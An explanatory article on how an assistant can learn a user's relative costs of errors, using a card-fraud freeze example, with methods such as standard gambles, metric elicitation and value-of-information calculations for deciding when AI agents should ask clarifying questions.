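| Standard gamble | You can have a needless freeze for certain or take a chance of a missed fraud. At what chance would the two be equally bad? | 5% | 50% |
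| Time trade-off | How many hours of free time would you give up to avoid a needless freeze? And to avoid a missed fraud? | 0.5 and 10 | 5 and 10 |
| Scales of anticipated regret (the emotion) | From 0 to 100, how much would you regret a needless freeze? And a missed fraud? | 4 and 80 | 40 and 80 |
| Discrete choice | Plan A means one needless freeze a year and a 4% chance of a missed fraud. Plan B means no needless freezes and a 10% chance. Which do you prefer? | A | B |
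| Comparison of error tables | Out of 1,000 payments, system A misses 2 frauds and makes 50 needless freezes. System B misses 6 and makes 10. Which do you prefer? | A | B |

### Asking for numbers

The shortest question asks directly for the ratio, meaning how many times worse one error is than the other. The answer is exactly what the threshold formula needs, but people find it hard to give. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people whether it was worse for a medical system to label many cancer patients as low risk or many healthy patients as high risk. All ten could say which was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse.

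An indifference probability gives the threshold directly. It also reflects a person's attitude to risk, which a comparison of dollar losses does not. But the answers are less reliable at low probabilities, because many people would use either 5% or 1% to mean "very unlikely", even though those thresholds correspond to cost ratios of 19 and 99.

The standard gamble measures how bad an outcome is by the risk a person would take to avoid it. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes how a medical interviewer varies the chance that a pill will cure the patient instead of killing them, until the patient changes their answer about whether they would take it.

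In the card version, the traveler answers 50%, although their threshold is 33%. The two numbers differ because someone who accepts the certain freeze always bears its cost, while someone who freezes the card over a suspicious payment bears it only if the payment is genuine. The traveler's answer is the cost of a needless freeze as a fraction of the cost of a missed fraud, here 1/2. The threshold is that fraction divided by one plus the fraction, or 1/3. An assistant that used 50% as the threshold would leave the card open at a 40% chance of fraud, when it should freeze the card.

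A time trade-off avoids probabilities. Medical researchers usually ask how many years of life a patient would give up to spend the rest in good health, and the card version uses hours of free time instead. The calculation assumes that the tenth hour is worth as much to the person as the first.

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, object that standard gambles and time trade-offs are slow, demand a lot of thought and can give biased results. Ordinary rating scales are easier, but they don't show what trade-offs a person would make. They instead use two scales from 0 to 100, on which physicians rate how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment and how much they would regret giving an unnecessary one. A physician who answers 60 and 30 considers the first mistake twice as bad, so the threshold for treating is 1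 / (1 + 2), or 33%. The questions ask for an overall feeling because most treatments have several good and bad effects, which are very hard to trade off one by one.

These scales are quick, but they can't express large ratios. With whole numbers, the highest ratio short of infinity is 100. The median professional in the bowel cancer study, who would accept 1,250 needless colonoscopies to find one more cancer, could not have recorded that view. Answering 0 for needless treatment puts the threshold at 0%, which means treating everyone. (The paper gives 100% for this case, which is backwards.)

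Regret can also differ from cost. A cardholder might blame themselves for a freeze they ordered but not for a theft they failed to stop, even if the theft cost them more. The method as described also measures the physician's regret, which may poorly predict how the patient would feel.

A discrete choice doesn't require the person to give any numbers, but each answer reveals less. Plan A in the table adds one needless freeze and removes 6 percentage points of risk, so a person who chooses it shows only that their cost ratio is above about 17 (1 divided by 0.06). Researchers therefore combine many choices, as in the bowel cancer study.

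### Metric elicitation

Of these techniques, comparing error tables has the most developed theory. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, such as fraudulent and genuine payments, and a metric is the score someone uses to judge it. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "metric elicitation" for the problem of recovering the metric a user has in mind from as few comparisons as possible.

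The user compares confusion matrices, which are tables that give the share of all cases that are true positives (TP), false positives, false negatives and true negatives (TN). Two of these four numbers are enough to work out the others. If 2% of payments are fraudulent and a system catches 1.8%, it must miss 0.2%, and the same reasoning applies to genuine payments. The simplest metric is linear, which means that it is a weighted sum:

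score = (1 − a) × TP + a × TN

The weights add up to 1 because only their ratio affects which table scores higher. Catching a fraud instead of missing it is worth c_FN to the user, and leaving the card open for a genuine payment instead of freezing it is worth c_FP. So a equals c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), which is the decision threshold, and finding the user's metric is the same task as finding their threshold.

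Every threshold that a system could use produces its own table. At a threshold near 0 it freezes the card for almost any payment and misses almost no fraud, and at a threshold near 1 it does the reverse. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the user's score rises to a single peak as the threshold increases and then falls. A comparison of two neighboring tables therefore shows in which direction the peak lies. The search works as follows:

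1. Mark five evenly spaced thresholds across the current range, which at first means 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Show the user the tables for each neighboring pair and ask which one they prefer. This takes four comparisons.
3. Keep the half of the range that surrounds the preferred table. If the user prefers the table for 0.25 to both of its neighbors, for example, keep the range from 0 to 0.5.
4. Repeat until the range is as narrow as required.

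Each round halves the range. Narrowing it to below 0.05 takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons, and below 0.005 takes eight rounds, or 32, so a tenfold gain in precision takes only 12 more comparisons. The number of comparisons grows logarithmically with precision, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do better than logarithmic growth. A method can still use fewer questions per round. Asking "Would you want a freeze at a 25% chance of fraud?" halves a range of 0 to 50% with one question instead of four.

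The theory assumes that users may choose wrongly when two tables are almost equally good for them, but not when the difference is large. More comparisons reduce part of the error in the final weights. The rest depends on how large a difference must be for the user to notice it reliably, and no number of comparisons removes it. Hiranandani and colleagues recovered the weights to within 0.01 for simulated users with known linear metrics, but this doesn't show whether real people have such metrics, because the simulated users were given theirs.

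Ali and colleagues were the first to try the method on real people. Over a video call, their ten participants, all aged 25 to 28 and well educated, compared systems for detecting breast cancer. Flow charts and bar charts showed each system's results for 100 patients. The search stopped when the range of possible thresholds was narrower than 0.05. The weights it found imply that six participants considered a missed cancer six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. Two others considered it about twice as bad, and the remaining two about 31 times as bad.

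The participants then answered 15 more randomly chosen comparisons. The recovered metric predicted at least 87% of the answers for nine of the ten participants and 73% for the other. This is encouraging, but Ali and colleagues point out that the study had no baseline. A random pair often includes one table that almost anyone would prefer, so assuming a ratio of 6 for everyone might have predicted nearly as many answers. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, calls the user study preliminary. He also extends the theory to users who weigh accuracy against fairness between groups, which would matter for a tool that screens tenants.

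The fixed precision suits some users better than others. After five halvings, the range of possible thresholds is 1/32 wide. For the two participants with a ratio of about 31, this means the true ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 63. For the participant with the lowest ratio, the range is only 1.7 to 1.9, which is far more precise than anyone needs. Halving the range of ratios on a logarithmic scale instead would spread the precision more usefully.

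### Stopping when the answer is clear

An assistant handling a single payment can stop searching once the remaining range excludes the current chance of fraud, here 15%. The table shows such a search for both cardholders.

| Would you want a freeze if the chance of fraud were… | At home | Range left | Traveling | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one in two? | Yes | 0 to 50% | Yes | 0 to 50% |
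| one in four? | Yes | 0 to 25% | No | 25 to 50% |
| one in eight? | Yes | 0 to 12.5% | Not asked | |
| **Action at 15%** | **Freeze** | | **Leave open** | |

The assistant could have finished in one question by asking about a 15% chance, but starting further away has two advantages. Chajewska and colleagues note that people answer most reliably when the probability in the question is far from their threshold, and least reliably when it is right next to it. The answers also place the traveler's threshold between 25% and 50%, so the assistant would need another question only for later payments whose chance of fraud is in that range.

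One mistaken answer can make a search like this lead to the wrong action. If the person at home misreads the second question and says no, the range becomes 25% to 50%, the search stops, and the assistant leaves the card open when it should not. If the traveler says yes by mistake, the range becomes 0 to 25%. Correct answers to the next two questions, at 12.5% and 18.75%, then narrow it to between 18.75% and 25%. That range excludes the traveler's true threshold of 33%, but the assistant still correctly leaves the card open. An assistant can catch some mistakes by stating the result before it acts, such as telling the cardholder that it will leave the card open unless fraud is more likely than one in four.

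The order of the questions also matters. People's final answers differ depending on whether the interviewer keeps halving the range, alternates between high and low numbers as in the warfarin study, or moves down in small steps, according to research that Chajewska and colleagues cite. Similarly, when economists ask what people would pay for things like a cleaner environment, answers tend to drift toward the first amount mentioned. Opening with "one in two" may therefore produce higher thresholds than opening with "one in a hundred".

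### Choosing the next question

Many decisions involve more than two costs. Chajewska and colleagues work with a model of prenatal testing in which a woman can have one of two tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome, or neither. Both tests can cause a miscarriage, and the earlier one is more accurate but riskier. The model has more than 70 possible outcomes, because it matters to many women whether they knew the result and whether they could become pregnant again. Going through a full standard gamble for each outcome would be exhausting. Doctors had often used one set of values for everybody instead, which led to a recommendation that all women over 35 have a test.

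Chajewska and colleagues begin with a probability distribution over the values a patient might have, based on data from similar people. Their program calculates the best plan under that distribution and estimates how much the patient would lose on average if it recommended that plan now. If the expected loss is small enough, it stops and recommends the plan. Otherwise it asks the standard-gamble question whose answer would improve the decision most on average, updates the distribution, and repeats the calculation. Successive questions can concern different outcomes, since the method doesn't require an exact value for any of them.

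Chajewska and colleagues prove that only a few of the infinitely many probabilities a program could ask about are worth considering. The expected value of each plan changes in a straight line as the patient's value for one outcome changes, so the best plan switches only where two of these lines cross. The most useful probability to ask about is always at one of these crossings. In the card example, the only crossing is the break-even cost ratio of about 5.7.

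Choosing one question at a time can fail when two answers matter only in combination. Suppose a needless freeze costs 1 unit if the cardholder is at home *and* has a second card, and 10 units otherwise. Half of cardholders are at home and, independently, half have a second card. If the assistant asks nothing, it should leave the card open, at an expected cost of 3 units.

Learning that the cardholder is at home wouldn't change this, because a needless freeze would still cost 5.5 units on average, and freezing would cost 4.7. Learning only that they have a second card wouldn't change it either. A program that looks only one question ahead therefore gives each question a value of zero and asks neither. But asking both would identify the quarter of cardholders for whom freezing costs 0.85 units instead of 3, which saves about 0.54 units per cardholder on average.

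*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes a program that plans the whole sequence of questions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of a series of choices made while something important stays hidden, here the user's values. Each question carries a penalty for the effort of answering it, and the process ends when the program makes the decision. Exact solutions are impractical because values vary continuously, so Boutilier approximates them. The program can do the heavy computation beforehand and respond quickly during the conversation.

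Boutilier also allows for some chance that each answer is wrong. A mistaken answer then makes the user's true values look less likely but doesn't rule them out, so later answers can correct it. This would help the person at home who misread the second question, if more questions followed.

### A language model as interviewer

People rarely describe their costs as standard gambles. A traveler is more likely to tell an assistant that they are in Lisbon with one card and need it to keep working. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to hold this kind of conversation and a separate mathematical model to track what the user wants.

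Their system, also called GUIDE, recommends investment portfolios. It maintains 200 candidate descriptions of the user, each giving a weight to concerns such as risk, fees and sustainability. Every answer makes some candidates more probable and others less. The system can ask several types of question, including choices between two portfolios, comparisons of two concerns and questions about firm rules. It favors the question that should most reduce uncertainty about how the user would rank the portfolios, and the language model puts that question into words. When the user writes freely, the language model rates what the remark implies about each concern, and the system uses those ratings to update the candidates. It can also add a concern that the designers left out.

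The weights are therefore outside the language model, where developers can inspect and correct them. A similar system for the card could store a range of cost ratios, lower it after the remark about Lisbon, and show the traveler the new range.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five invented investors, played by Claude Sonnet 5, with 50 conversations for each. They measured regret, which is how far the recommended portfolio fell short of the best of the 75 available for that investor. After one question, average regret was 0.278 for GUIDE, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL, two earlier systems. After five questions, GUIDE's average regret had fallen to 0.038, more than 90% below that of either earlier system.

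Part of this lead may come from the language models, since GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 and both earlier systems ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison with stripped-down versions of GUIDE is fairer. Versions that lacked the investor survey data GUIDE starts from, or the ability to discover new concerns, began with regret above 0.44. A version that had both but asked only for choices between two portfolios began at 0.279, almost the same as the full system. For two of the investors, this simpler version did better than the full system by the end of the 15 questions, because the full system found a good recommendation early but didn't stay with it consistently.

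GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 were stronger competitors when they conducted the interview without an explicit utility model. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors but was only competitive for the other three. An explicit model is therefore useful more because people can inspect it than because it greatly improves accuracy.

The larger limitation is that each simulated investor had fixed weights, combined in a weighted sum like the one GUIDE assumes. The test shows that the system can recover such weights when they exist. Tiwari and colleagues say that studies with people should come next.

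### Do people tell the two errors apart?

People may not respond to error rates as these methods assume. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, tested this with 207 people, mostly students, at the University of Arkansas. Each participant started with 25 dollars and would lose 20 if the computer drew a black ball, unless they had paid 5 for protection. Needless protection therefore cost 5 dollars, and a missed black ball cost 15 (the loss of 20 minus the 5 saved by not buying protection). The cost ratio was 3, so someone indifferent to risk should buy protection when the chance of a black ball is above a threshold of 25%.

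Before deciding on protection, participants could buy a hint about the ball's color from a randomly chosen member of a group of "gremlins". Some gremlins were honest, some always said black (producing false positives) and some always said white (producing false negatives). Participants knew who was in the group but not which gremlin would speak. The researchers varied the group and the chance of a black ball, and asked how much each participant would pay for the hint.

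False positives should matter more when black balls are rare, because most balls are then white and any white ball can set off a false alarm, while false negatives should matter more when black balls are common. For someone who is indifferent to risk and finds the hint worth buying, a rise of 10 percentage points in the false-positive rate should lower the hint's value by 0.1 × (1 − π) × 5 dollars, where π is the chance of a black ball. The same rise in the false-negative rate should lower it by 0.1 × π × 15 dollars.

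| Chance of a black ball | Fall in value from 10 points more false positives | Fall in value from 10 points more false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 | $0.15 |
| 20% | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| 30% | $0.35 | $0.45 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.75 |

At every chance of a black ball, participants' offers instead fell by nearly the same amount for either kind of error. This was easy to miss because average offers were close to the correct value, but only 22% of individual offers were within 50 cents of it.

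Such answers could badly mislead an assistant that infers costs from them. If offers fall equally for both errors, the formulas imply a cost ratio of (1 − π)/π. An analyst would conclude that participants considered a missed black ball nine times as bad as needless protection when black balls were rare (10%), and equally bad when they were common (50%). In dollars, a missed black ball always cost three times as much as needless protection.

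Ugarov and colleagues think that many participants didn't distinguish the two errors and looked only at how many gremlins were dishonest. When asked to explain their decisions about protection, 70 of 206 participants mentioned the presence or share of dishonest gremlins. Participants' choices also fit this explanation. If a group contains only honest gremlins and ones that always say black, a gremlin who says white must be honest, so the ball is certainly white. Yet 28% of participants paid for protection then, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest.

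The researchers also considered attitudes to risk, distorted perception of probabilities, anchoring on earlier rounds, a liking for information that can't affect the decision, and participants' expectations of their own mistakes. Some of these contributed, but none explained the whole pattern.

Some of the confusion may be specific to the gremlins, which are an odd way to present a warning system, but a similar problem appears in a survey about travel surveillance. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), people said how many of 200 passengers an algorithm could legitimately flag by mistake in order to catch criminals. Someone who would accept 25 false alarms to catch one criminal should accept about 50 to catch two. Yet the number of criminals caught made no detectable difference to the answers. The answers did differ by mode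 of travel, averaging 25.8 for air passengers and 22.1 for sea passengers. Dividing the answers by the number of criminals caught would give a different "cost ratio" for each version of the question. The same insensitivity to numbers might partly explain the extreme tolerance for false alarms in cancer screening.

The format of the question can help. Ugarov and colleagues recommend better ways to show what each error will cost, and point out that medical professionals make better decisions when they see expected numbers of patients instead of conditional probabilities. A table that compares 4 more missed frauds with 40 more needless freezes already accounts for how rare fraud is, whereas users told that one system misses 10% of frauds and another 30% have to account for that themselves. Participants in Ali and colleagues' study asked for such percentages, and the researchers recommend adding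 them, but the gremlin experiment suggests that percentages could make the comparison feel easier while making the answers worse.

An assistant can also work out the probabilities, which people do badly. In a simpler task before the gremlins appeared, participants were told the chance of a black ball and decided whether to pay for protection. The share who paid rose from 13% at a 10% chance to 70% at a 30% chance. About 70% of participants never paid at one probability and then declined at a higher one. Of the 63 who did, 48 were out of order by only one step of 5 percentage points. People seem to answer fairly sensibly when someone else has worked out the probability and they only have to decide what to do about it.

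### Are there values to measure?

Some psychologists question a more basic assumption of all these techniques, that the user already has a cost ratio and only has to report it. In 1991 Baruch Fischhoff asked of people's values, "Is there anything in there?" and contrasted two views. According to one, people have a value for almost anything, and a clear question will bring it out. According to the other, they have firm values only about a few basic, familiar matters and must work out the rest when asked. If the second view is right, asking users for a cost ratio partly creates the ratio they report.

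Paul Slovic's work on preference reversals is some of the best evidence that people's answers depend on how they are asked. In 1971 he and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that many people who choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one still put a higher price on the unlikely one. Their preference depends on whether the researcher asks for a choice or a price, so neither answer can simply be a report of a value they already had. Measurements of error costs have the same problem. Chajewska and colleagues say it is well documented that different techniques give very different results for the same person, and that many people answer inconsistently even after training.

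If this is right, an assistant's choice of question partly determines the cost ratio it gets. For example, a bank that wanted to freeze fewer cards could start by asking cardholders about a 50% chance of fraud, have them imagine their card being declined at dinner, and still truthfully say that it was following their wishes.

John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade accepted in 1999 that people often construct their preferences, but still thought measuring them could be worthwhile. Because some processes for constructing a preference are better than others, they proposed a "building code" for doing it well. By this standard, an assistant should explain the possible errors before asking about them, avoid suggesting a number and let people revise their answers.

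The assistant should also ask in more than one way and compare the answers. Suppose the traveler says that a missed fraud is twice as bad as a needless freeze, but also wants a freeze whenever the chance of fraud is above 5%. The first answer implies freezing only above about 33%, while the second implies that a missed fraud is 19 times as bad as a needless freeze. If the chance of fraud is 15%, the answers lead to different actions, so the assistant should point out the conflict and ask which answer is closer to what the traveler wants. It can skip the question at 50%, since both answers lead to a freeze. Agreement between two answers is weaker evidence that they are accurate than it seems, because a person may remember the first and adjust the second to match.

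The stronger reply is that most decisions don't require an exact ratio. Suppose the person at home says "ten times worse" but would have said twenty after careful reflection. Their threshold becomes 9.1% instead of 4.8%, so the assistant takes the wrong action only for payments with a chance of fraud between those two figures. Each of these mistakes adds at most 0.9 units of expected loss, slightly less than the loss from one needless freeze. A system that had no answer from the person and used a 50% cut-off would be wrong about every payment between 4.8% and 50%, and a single mistake could add up to 9.5 units.

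How far this helps depends on how unstable the answers are. Shifts by a factor of two rarely change the decision, but the bleeds in the Japanese study differed sixfold in weight, and a sixfold shift would move the threshold for the person at home from 4.8% to 23%. Answers are probably more stable when the outcome is familiar, as Fischhoff's second view would suggest. Someone who has been stranded abroad without a card knows what it is like, but few people know in advance how they would feel about a perforated bowel or a disabling stroke, so a patient's first answer about those deserves much less weight. If two reasonable ways of asking put such a patient on opposite sides of the threshold, a third question may only add another constructed answer. The assistant can then describe what each choice would mean and leave the patient time to think, if the illness allows it.

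## When is a question worth the user's time?

Even a well-worded question takes some of the user's attention, and the answer may not change what the assistant does. To decide whether to ask, an assistant can estimate the value of information, which is how much a decision is expected to improve if the assistant learns something first. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the idea in a classic 1961 book. For a question about error costs, the calculation takes only a few lines.

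### What an answer can change

Suppose the assistant estimates a 15% chance that the payment is fraudulent. It knows that 70% of such cardholders are at home and 30% are traveling, but not which group this one is in. As before, a missed fraud costs 20 units, and a needless freeze costs 1 unit at home and 10 units while traveling. Leaving the card open loses 0.15 × 20 = 3.0 units on average. A needless freeze costs 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units on average, so freezing the card loses 0.85 × 3.7 = 3.145 units on average. If the assistant can't ask, it should leave the card open.

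If it asks first, it can freeze the card for someone at home, who then loses 0.85 units, and leave it open for a traveler, who loses 3.0. The average is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 1.495. In general,

value of asking = expected loss of the best action chosen in ignorance − expected loss when the action can fit the answer

which here is 3.0 − 1.495, or about 1.5 units. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

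| Chance of fraud | Leave the card open | Freeze the card | Ask, then act | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.400 | 3.626 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.000 | 3.330 | 1.230 | 0.770 |
| 15% | 3.000 | 3.145 | 1.495 | 1.505 |
| 25% | 5.000 | 2.775 | 2.025 | 0.750 |
| 60% | 12.000 | 1.480 | 1.480 | 0 |

At 2%, both kinds of cardholder would want the card left open, and at 60% both would want it frozen, so asking about their costs of error can't change the action. The question is useful only when the probability lies between the thresholds of the users the assistant might be dealing with, here 4.8% and 33%. Even then, its benefit has to outweigh the burden of answering. If answering takes half a unit of the cardholder's attention, the range shrinks to between about 8% and 28%.

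The question's value also equals the chance that the answer will change the action, multiplied by the gain when it does. At 15%, the assistant would leave the card open without asking. That is wrong for the 70% of cardholders who are at home and costs each of them an extra 2.15 units, so the question is worth 0.7 × 2.15, or about 1.5 units, as before. If a flight booking had already made the assistant 98% sure that the cardholder was traveling, the question would be worth only 0.02 × 2.15, or about 0.04 units.

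A ten-second question costs about 8 cents for a user who values their time at 30 dollars an hour. It is well worth asking if a unit is a dollar, but it costs more than the answer can save if a unit is a cent.

The assistant can ask about a user's circumstances instead of costs. Because these cardholders differ only in their circumstances, "Are you traveling?" serves the same purpose as a question about the cost ratio and is far easier to answer. This shortcut fails when people in the same circumstances differ in what they mind, as the patients considering warfarin did.

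A question about the facts can be worth even more. If the cardholder can say reliably whether the payment is theirs, the answer removes the whole expected loss of 3.0 units, twice what the question about travel saves. Questions about costs are therefore most useful when the user can't establish the facts. For example, someone with chest pain can say how much they would mind a needless trip to hospital, even though they can't tell the assistant whether it is an emergency.

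### How language models estimate the value

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models make this calculation during a conversation. Their agent repeats the following steps:

1. It lists what the user might want or have, and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, revises its probabilities as if it had received that answer, and finds the best action's expected score.
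4. It averages these scores over the answers, then subtracts the best expected score available without asking and the cost of the question.
5. It asks the question with the highest result if that is above zero. Otherwise it acts.

The method uses only prompts and requires no training. The researchers tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, choosing a flight for a user after seeing their last five choices, and shopping from a deliberately vague request. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a correct animal guess earned 1, so the same level of uncertainty justified asking more questions about a patient than about an animal.

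Two conversations chosen as illustrations show the effect. In a guessing game where each question deducted 0.05 points, the agent correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident. An agent following a rival rule, to keep asking until 90% confident, took 17. When diagnosing a patient, the rival agent stopped after nine questions and was wrong, while the first agent judged the stakes high enough to ask 13.

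The next table gives Gemini's combined scores for animals and diseases, with about ten animal games for every diagnosis. For each question cost, the researchers tried many versions of the simpler rules and reported the best.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best simpler rule | What that rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asks until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asks until 90% confident |
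| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asks five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asks until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asks nothing |

The agent's results at low and middling costs are impressive because, unlike the simpler rules, it was not tuned for each cost. Dong and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best of these rules in 18 of 20 conditions. In the bottom row, however, it did worse than an agent that never asks. An agent that valued questions correctly could not do worse on average, since it can always choose not to ask, so this one must have overestimated the value of its questions. This may be partly because the models were less well calibrated about diseases than about animals.

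A larger difference from the card example is that in these tasks, the developers told the agent what each outcome was worth, and it only had to find out facts or tastes. In the card example, the unknown is how bad each error would be. The same steps should work with possible cost ratios in place of possible diseases, but the experiments didn't try this. An agent would also need a fair idea of how cost ratios vary among its users, and little such data exists outside a few medical decisions.

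A simpler approach is to ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to do this in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. But some uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. When the chance of fraud is 2%, asking about travel removes all doubt about the cardholder's costs, yet the assistant should do the same thing whatever the answer.

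### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Sometimes an assistant can act first and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that accounts for this option when deciding whether to ask a question. The value of asking is the expected score of acting on the answer, minus the effort of reading the question and replying. The value of acting now is the expected score of the action, plus what the assistant could gain from a second attempt if the user corrects the first, minus the effort of the correction. The assistant asks only if the value of asking is higher.

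The main test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could mean the 1947 film or a remake. The model generated five guesses about what the user meant and weighted them by how well they fit the conversation. It then generated five possible questions and simulated the user's reply to each question under each guess. Messages carried no penalty up to a word limit, after which the penalty rose with length. The tightest limit was 100 words for the user to read and 50 to write. Another language model took the role of the user.

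The table shows results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison method is a version of REVOIR that assigns value to reducing uncertainty instead of improving the answer.

| Method and word limit | Questions when no correction is possible | Questions when the user can correct | Corrections | Questions and corrections together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tightest | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
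| REVOIR, loosest | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |
| Uncertainty version, tightest | 1.96 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 3.63 |
| Uncertainty version, loosest | 9.06 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 10.21 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions once users could correct it. Users still replied slightly more often in total at the tightest limit, but less often at every looser one. The answers were at least as good as before, scoring 0.56 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking and correcting improved the answers only modestly. The same model scored 0.49 with no interaction, and 0.62 when it was given the correct answer and only had to rephrase it.

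A second test used cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, and users could not correct the agent afterward. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 percentage points better than a policy of always asking.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering, it often covered every likely meaning of a question, for instance by listing the actors from four versions of a film. This approach outscored all the methods that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalize length, so the result overstates the advantage, but when a question has only a few possible meanings, answering each can spare the user both a clarifying question and the need to correct a wrong guess.

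In the card example, the question can be pointless if a mistake is easy to correct. Suppose the bank's app lets people undo a freeze with one tap, so that a needless freeze causes even the traveler a loss of only 1 unit. The threshold is then 4.8% for everyone, so the assistant should freeze the card at a 15% chance of fraud. The expected loss is 0.85 units, less than the 1.495 it could achieve by asking about travel when a freeze was hard to undo.

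This depends on the user noticing in time. If there is only a 50% chance that travelers see the notification before they need the card, the average loss from a needless freeze is 5.5 units, and asking first is again worth about half a unit. Also, only one of the two errors may be reversible. The bank can lift a freeze within seconds, but if the assistant wrongly leaves the card open, the bank may never recover the stolen money. An undo button is therefore a reason to freeze more readily.

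People may also correct an AI less often than simulated users do. When nine volunteers reviewed some of the conversations, they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Most of these answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. An AI therefore can't rely on users to correct errors that are hard to see.

Today's agents seem to handle corrections well. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a set of office tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 did best when the user gave specific feedback on finished work. They did worse when the user interrupted them midway, and worst when they needed to ask for missing information, because they often guessed instead of asking.

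### Early or late in a long task

An agent that repairs software or prepares a report may take a hundred steps, so it also has to choose when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the value of a late answer. If a share C of the agent's work by some point depends on the missing information, an answer at that point is worth at most 1 − C times its value at the start. For example, if an agent has built three quarters of a report for the wrong year, asking about the year then is worth at most a quarter of what it would have been worth at the start.

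To measure the effect, the researchers removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a chosen point, whether or not the agent had asked. The missing piece might be the goal, an input such as which file to use, or a constraint such as a spending limit. The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. The tool-use tasks took 6 to 20 steps, and the code repairs took up to 121.

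| Missing information | Given at the start | After 10% of the task | After 50% | After 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, code repair | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal at the start but very little by halfway, while the value of learning an input fell more gradually. Gulati and colleagues say in their summary that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their code repair results contradict this, since information helped even when it arrived after 90% of the work was done. Each row rests on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. A third set of tasks,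 simulated office work, was so hard for the agents that timing barely mattered.

When three models from late 2025 could choose when to ask questions during the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions came too late to help with a missing goal, but early enough to help with many missing inputs.

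None of the removed information was about error costs, which probably follow a different pattern. Suppose an agent is sorting a mailbox and doesn't know how much the user would mind losing an old message. It can read and label thousands of messages before the answer matters, and by then it may have found that each one is clearly either worthless or worth keeping, so it doesn't need to ask. The natural time to ask is just before the first action the agent can't undo. If the user will be asleep by then, the agent has to ask earlier or put off the deletions until morning.

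### What a question costs the user

The effort of answering depends partly on when the question arrives. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which interruptions in the middle of a task led to slower work, more errors and more anxiety than interruptions at natural breaks. A question asked at the best point in the agent's work may therefore interrupt the user at a bad time, especially if the user has moved on to something else.

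Having to wait in case an agent needs help is also a burden on the user. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that users of one web agent spent an average of only 24 seconds intervening in a standard task, while the agent worked for 93 seconds. Yet they were neutral about whether it had saved them time, perhaps because they had to watch it throughout. They were happier with a version that involved them only when necessary.

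Some questions also take more effort to answer than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts each question as one unit of effort, then adds up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have done without it. For example, an agent can avoid asking a customer to confirm their only order, but it has to ask about a replacement because only the customer can approve one. Human raters compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, and their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

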